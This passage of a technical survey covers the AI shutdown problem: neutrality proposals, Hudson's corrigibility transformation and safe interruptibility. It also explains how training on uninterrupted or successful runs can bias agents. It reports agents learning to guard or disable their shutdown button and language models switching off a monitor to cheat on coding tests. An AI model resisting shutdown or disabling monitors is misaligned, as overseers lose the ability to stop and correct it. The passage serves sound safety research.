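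Thornley gives several reasons to expect little harm from this. An agent that allows shutdown and survives also gets good news, since people have apparently decided to let it continue. He thinks this news will usually matter more, because agents will be less sure of what people will do than of their own power. Both kinds of evidence matter less as the agent learns more about itself and its overseers, while the drawbacks of resisting remain. People can add to these drawbacks by training the agent to dislike resisting, even imperfectly, or by pledging not to trade with agents that resist.

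He also argues that the agent will barely try, because surviving after a feeble attempt is even better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. In his example, a feeble attempt raises the chance of survival from 10% to only 10.01%, but is worth 11 paperclips given survival. The agent therefore prefers it to a serious attempt that would raise the chance to 90%.

This is reassuring if the agent is probably weak. But a feeble attempt succeeds exactly when the agent is powerful enough not to need a better one, and that is when we most need the shutdown button.

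### What the agent gives up by ignoring the odds

Critics also object to Neutrality itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares a neutral agent to a man deciding whether to pay his taxes. The man reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that in both cases he would rather have kept his money, so he should not pay. The man overlooks the fact that paying makes jail less likely.

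Thorstad's main example comes from experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grids. The agents can delay shutdown by stepping on a button. In a grid where an episode lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, a well-trained neutral agent chooses at random between the two lengths and collects as many coins as it can in that time. Designers could add any number of coins that the agent can reach only in the longer episode, and it would still pass them up about half the time. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and doubts that existing arguments about shutdown resistance justify accepting them.

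Thornley concedes a version of this problem. In his example, an agent can work for $1 or steal $2. If it works, it has a 99% chance of going on to earn another $100, and if it steals, only a 1% chance. A neutral agent steals because stealing pays $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late, even though this lowers its expected total from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can at least shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft.

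He denies that the agent is reasoning badly. The tax-dodger goes wrong because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so by its own standards it loses nothing when its acts make a short life more likely. As with the 2015 formula, the user bears the loss. But this defence doesn't extend easily to the robot, because an agent that doesn't care which of the two lives it gets has no reason of its own to build a machine that swaps one for the other.

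Hudson adds that Thornley's agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose the command fails once in a million times, and the agent can spend 1 util now to gain 10 if it survives. With equal weights on the two outcomes, it loses 1 if it is shut down and gains a net 9 if it survives, so it spends the util to prepare for surviving even though it will almost certainly be shut down.

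### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's own proposal, the corrigibility transformation, covers any change that people make to an agent's goal and treats shutdown as one such update. Designers first let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Every act then comes in two versions, one that refuses any update that arrives and one that accepts it. The agent predicts how well the refusing version would serve its original goal, and designers use this prediction as the reward for both versions. They add a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

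Reward for act a = E[original goal | a, refusing updates] + δ if the agent accepts updates.

The agent cares only about this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an act and before carrying it out. It has no reason to disable the button, because the prediction is already made as if the agent can refuse without penalty, and the bonus makes it accept. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the agent performs as well on the original goal as an untransformed agent, up to the point when someone requests an update.

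Hudson's summary describes the predictions as conditional on preventing updates. Despite the similar wording, this avoids the mistake in the 2015 formula, because refusing an update is an action the agent takes and not an observation like seeing the button unpressed. If the agent builds the arm, the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, an agent that refuses the update carries on and earns 0. The average still includes these bad cases, so the prediction for building the arm is 5, the same as for watching. In this example, the transformation therefore works like compensation for the actual result.

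It also shares some of that repair's weaknesses. The bystander's gift depends on the button staying unpressed, and refusing an update wouldn't save it, so the agent would still have a reason to guard its button. If a bet depends on whether the agent accepts an update, the agent will bet as though it were going to refuse, and anyone who knows it will accept can profit.

The assumption that the agent loses nothing by refusing may also be false. If people would respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the agent will predict this and have a reason to stop them from sending the update. Hudson notes that the reward doesn't penalise ways of blocking updates that involve no loss to the agent, and recommends ensuring that disrupting the update channel always involves at least a slight loss. Creating successors that don't accept updates needs a separate penalty, which requires a list of the acts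 that would create them.

Hudson tested the transformation in a grid where the agent had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of tests, about as often as the signal came. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in fewer than 10%. He also asked three language models to cheat on coding tests while being watched by a monitor that could have them shut down. They switched the monitor off in 73% of cases when given the ordinary goal, and in 1% when given the transformed one. In the prompt with the transformed goal, he told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it, so they may have just been following instructions. The agents couldn't make the signal depend on their luck in either experiment, so the results don't show whether trained agents would manage the news.

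The incentive could come back because of how an agent learns its predictions. Hudson observes that accepting and refusing have the same results when no update arrives, and suggests using those runs to improve the predictions for refusing. This is harmless if updates arrive at random, as they did in his grid. But suppose an agent builds the arm in 1,000 training runs and accepts every update. In the 500 runs with heads, no update arrives and the agent earns 10 each time. The 500 runs with tails end in a press, so they don't show what refusing would have achieved. If the agent learns only from the runs without an update, it will predict 10 for the arm instead of 5.

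Hudson also suggests letting the agent refuse some updates during training, but this helps only if the learning method gives those refusals enough weight. If the agent refuses 1% of updates, it sees 5 runs in which tails earns 0, so a simple average over all the usable runs is still about 9.9. The prediction would return to 5 only if designers counted each refusal 100 times, to stand in for the runs that the button cut short.

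## Do systems trained only on uninterrupted or successful runs make the same mistake?

They can, even if nobody writes a compensation term. If somebody deletes the interrupted runs before a system learns what its actions are worth, the system will overrate gambles, much as Hudson's agent would overrate the arm if it learned only from runs without an update. Systems that imitate successful runs overrate luck less, unless the threshold for success is very high.

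### Deleting the interrupted runs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If people sometimes stop it during training, it may learn to avoid being stopped. Developers might try to prevent this by deleting every interrupted run, so that the agent learns nothing about interruptions.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short online note, gives a counterexample. An agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one that is worth less on average, and people interrupt whenever the risky action goes badly. The table shows a version with 200 runs and averages in the same proportions as the note's.

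| Action and result | Reward without interruption | Runs | Runs interrupted | Runs left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Risky, goes well | 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Risky, goes badly | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The safe action is worth 3 on average and the risky one 2. After the interrupted runs are deleted, the risky action always earns 4 in the runs that remain, so the agent learns to prefer it. People then have to interrupt half of its runs.

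With enough runs, the average utility over the runs left after the deletion is E[U_N | not-Press; a], which is also what the 2015 formula makes an agent maximise. The agent with the formula knows the true odds, but an agent trained on the remaining runs has never seen the risky action fail, so it also has a false belief about those odds.

According to the note, the bias persists even if people miss some of the failures. In the table's example, if they interrupt a share q of the bad runs, the remaining risky runs earn an average of 4 / (2 − q). This average rises with q and exceeds 3 when q is above two thirds, so more careful supervision makes the problem worse.

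### Learning rules that avoid the bias

Keeping the interrupted runs can also mislead an agent. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, even though its designers care more about the boxes outside. Deleting the rainy trips would work in this case, because the rain doesn't affect what a trip would have earned. But Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that deletion is likely to introduce its own bias.

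Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, which they call safe interruptibility. This corresponds to planning under do(not-Press). They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When somebody presses the button, a backup policy (a rule for choosing actions) takes over and might move a robot away from a cliff. Whether this distorts what the agent learns depends on its learning rule.

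Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the latest action towards

reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state),

where γ is a discount for later rewards. The rule uses the best action in the next state even if a person then forces the agent to do something else, so the forced action doesn't lower the estimate. The data still show how often each action led to each state. In the table's example, a Q-learning agent would record that the risky action goes badly half the time. It would learn what the bad state is worth from the occasions when nobody stopped it there, and so would correctly value the risky action at 2. By the same reasoning, it would value the arm in the coin example at 5, the same as watching.

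Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action the agent takes next, even if that action is forced. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this can teach an agent to avoid interruption. In their example, the agent can get a reward of 1 per step by passing through a state where people can interrupt it, or 0.9 per step in a state where they can't. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, these options are worth 2 and 1.8 without interruptions. When interruptions take effect at least half the time, the first option is worth at most 1.75, so the agent chooses the second. Updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the forced one, fixes this.

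They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, could be repaired as easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists policy gradient, one such method, as unsafe alongside Sarsa, though a simple modification sometimes fixes it.

The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a finite number of states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. If every interruption worked from the start, the agent might never learn what would have happened if it had carried on. It therefore has to ignore some presses, though fewer over time. One schedule in the paper allows it to ignore up to 1 / log t of them at step t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, who use a similar schedule, note that it is meant for the worst case and that practical systems could reduce the share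 of ignored presses faster.

Another limitation is that the agent doesn't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that gets interrupted every night at 2am. They would want it to leave its work in good order beforehand, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, roughly summarises their method as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected. Read loosely, this summary could bring the bias back. If the agent uses the reward it expected before it saw how the risky action turned out, a failure leaves its estimate unchanged, just as deleting the run would, and every success raises the estimate until it reaches 4. If the agent instead uses the reward it expects after reaching the bad state, the estimate settles at 2.

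### When deletion is harmless

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify a case in which deletion causes no bias. They study several agents that learn at once and may learn from each other's interruptions. In their example, Adam sometimes takes control of his self-driving car to brake, but never when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars down, so Bob's car learns to follow so closely that Adam is afraid to brake, even though he still can.

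Their remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to delete that step from what they learn. This is harmless if, given the current state and all the agents' actions, the chance of an interruption is the same whatever the result. Each result then appears in the remaining steps in the same proportion as it would without interruptions. But if people interrupt whenever they see the agent arrive in a particular state, deleting those arrivals teaches the agent that it can never reach that state.

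This explains why deleting whole runs caused trouble in the table's example. People interrupted after the risky action had gone badly, so deleting those runs removed the evidence that it had gone badly. If they had deleted only the steps when they were in control, the agent would still have seen how often it reached the bad state.

### Asking a model for a high score

Systems that treat decisions as predictions provide a closer experimental parallel. The Decision Transformer, a well-known example, learns from recorded runs to predict the next action from the current situation and the run's eventual total reward. Its users then specify a high total and carry out the action it predicts. In effect, they choose what the agent usually did in the runs that went well.

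Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this method in games of chance. In the simplest, one action always pays 1 and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but has an average of −2.5. Suppose the data contain 100 runs of each action. A total of 1 then occurs in 100 safe runs and 50 runs of that gamble, so a model asked for a total of 1 will gamble a third of the time. Its average reward is

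(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17,

although it could have had 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

They also used a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048 and Connect Four against an opponent that, in a fifth of cases, never played in the rightmost column. They compared the Decision Transformer with a method that estimates the value of each action and with their own method, ESPER. ESPER groups the recorded runs so that knowing a run's group doesn't reveal how lucky the run was, then trains the model on each group's average reward. The table shows each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1.

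| Game | Decision Transformer | Value estimates | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper's text puts the Decision Transformer's score at no more than 0.2. The evidence from the other two games is clearer. In 2048, increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, did not improve the Decision Transformer's performance.

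Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such a model can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a run reached the target wouldn't change the odds of what happens after each action. An unpressed button doesn't meet this condition when the arm is in place. But the luck in these experiments came from the games, and the models had no shutdown button to connect to that luck. Neither this paper nor the work on interruption reports a system that built a device to press its own button.

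### Optimism in control as inference

A similar mistake can arise in planning, even when the agent knows the true odds. In an approach called control as inference, designers add a variable to each step that marks it as optimal or not. The higher a step's reward, the more likely it is to be marked optimal. The agent then assumes every step is optimal and infers which actions it probably took.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that this works well when actions have certain results, but encourages risk-taking when they don't. The value of an action becomes

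reward + log E[exp(value of the next state)],

where an ordinary planner would add the plain average, E[value of the next state]. The exponential gives the best outcomes far more weight. Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and otherwise leads to one worth 0. (The figures are illustrative.) Its average is 0.1, but the formula gives about 5.4, so the agent prefers it to a certain 5. If the bad state were worth −1,000, the average would fall to about −990 and the formula would still give about 5.4.

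Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it has some control over chance. When it supposes that all went well, it changes its estimate of how the world responds as well as of what it did. The usual fix is to hold the probabilities of the world's responses fixed and infer only the actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference.

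### Imitating success

Developers often have a language model produce many answers, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate. The improvement may be very small, however. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the data contain both equally often, the imitator's success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%.

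Imitating only successful runs is much safer than using the 2015 formula, which ignores how rare it is for the button to stay unpressed. An imitator copies each action in proportion to how often it appears among the successes. Suppose the data contain a million runs of a job that always succeeds and a million lottery tickets, each with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. About one success in a million comes from a ticket, so the imitator almost always does the job.

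The protection weakens if designers define success as a very high score. If only the jackpot counts, every success comes from a ticket, so the imitator always plays. Russo illustrates this with 100 options, one of which reliably scores about 0.9, while the rest average 0.5 but often score near 0 or 1. Raising the score required for success helps at first, because the reliable option reaches it more often than the others. Beyond a certain point, mostly volatile options reach it, and imitation lowers the average score.

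He also points out that an imitator can copy the actions in a lucky run but not the luck. This matters when the results of an action depend on chance, but not when a language model writes an answer by itself, since each word it chooses is just added to the text. His results are mathematical, and he mostly leaves aside errors from limited data and imperfect training.

Imitation can also bring back the original shutdown problem. Suppose designers keep only the runs that nobody interrupted and train an agent to copy them. In the first example, guarding the button cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. If the designers start with 100 guarded and 100 unguarded runs, they keep on average 90 guarded and 50 unguarded ones, so the imitator guards its button 64% of the time, up from 50%. The overall chance of a press falls from 30% to about 24%, and it would keep falling if the designers repeated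 the process.
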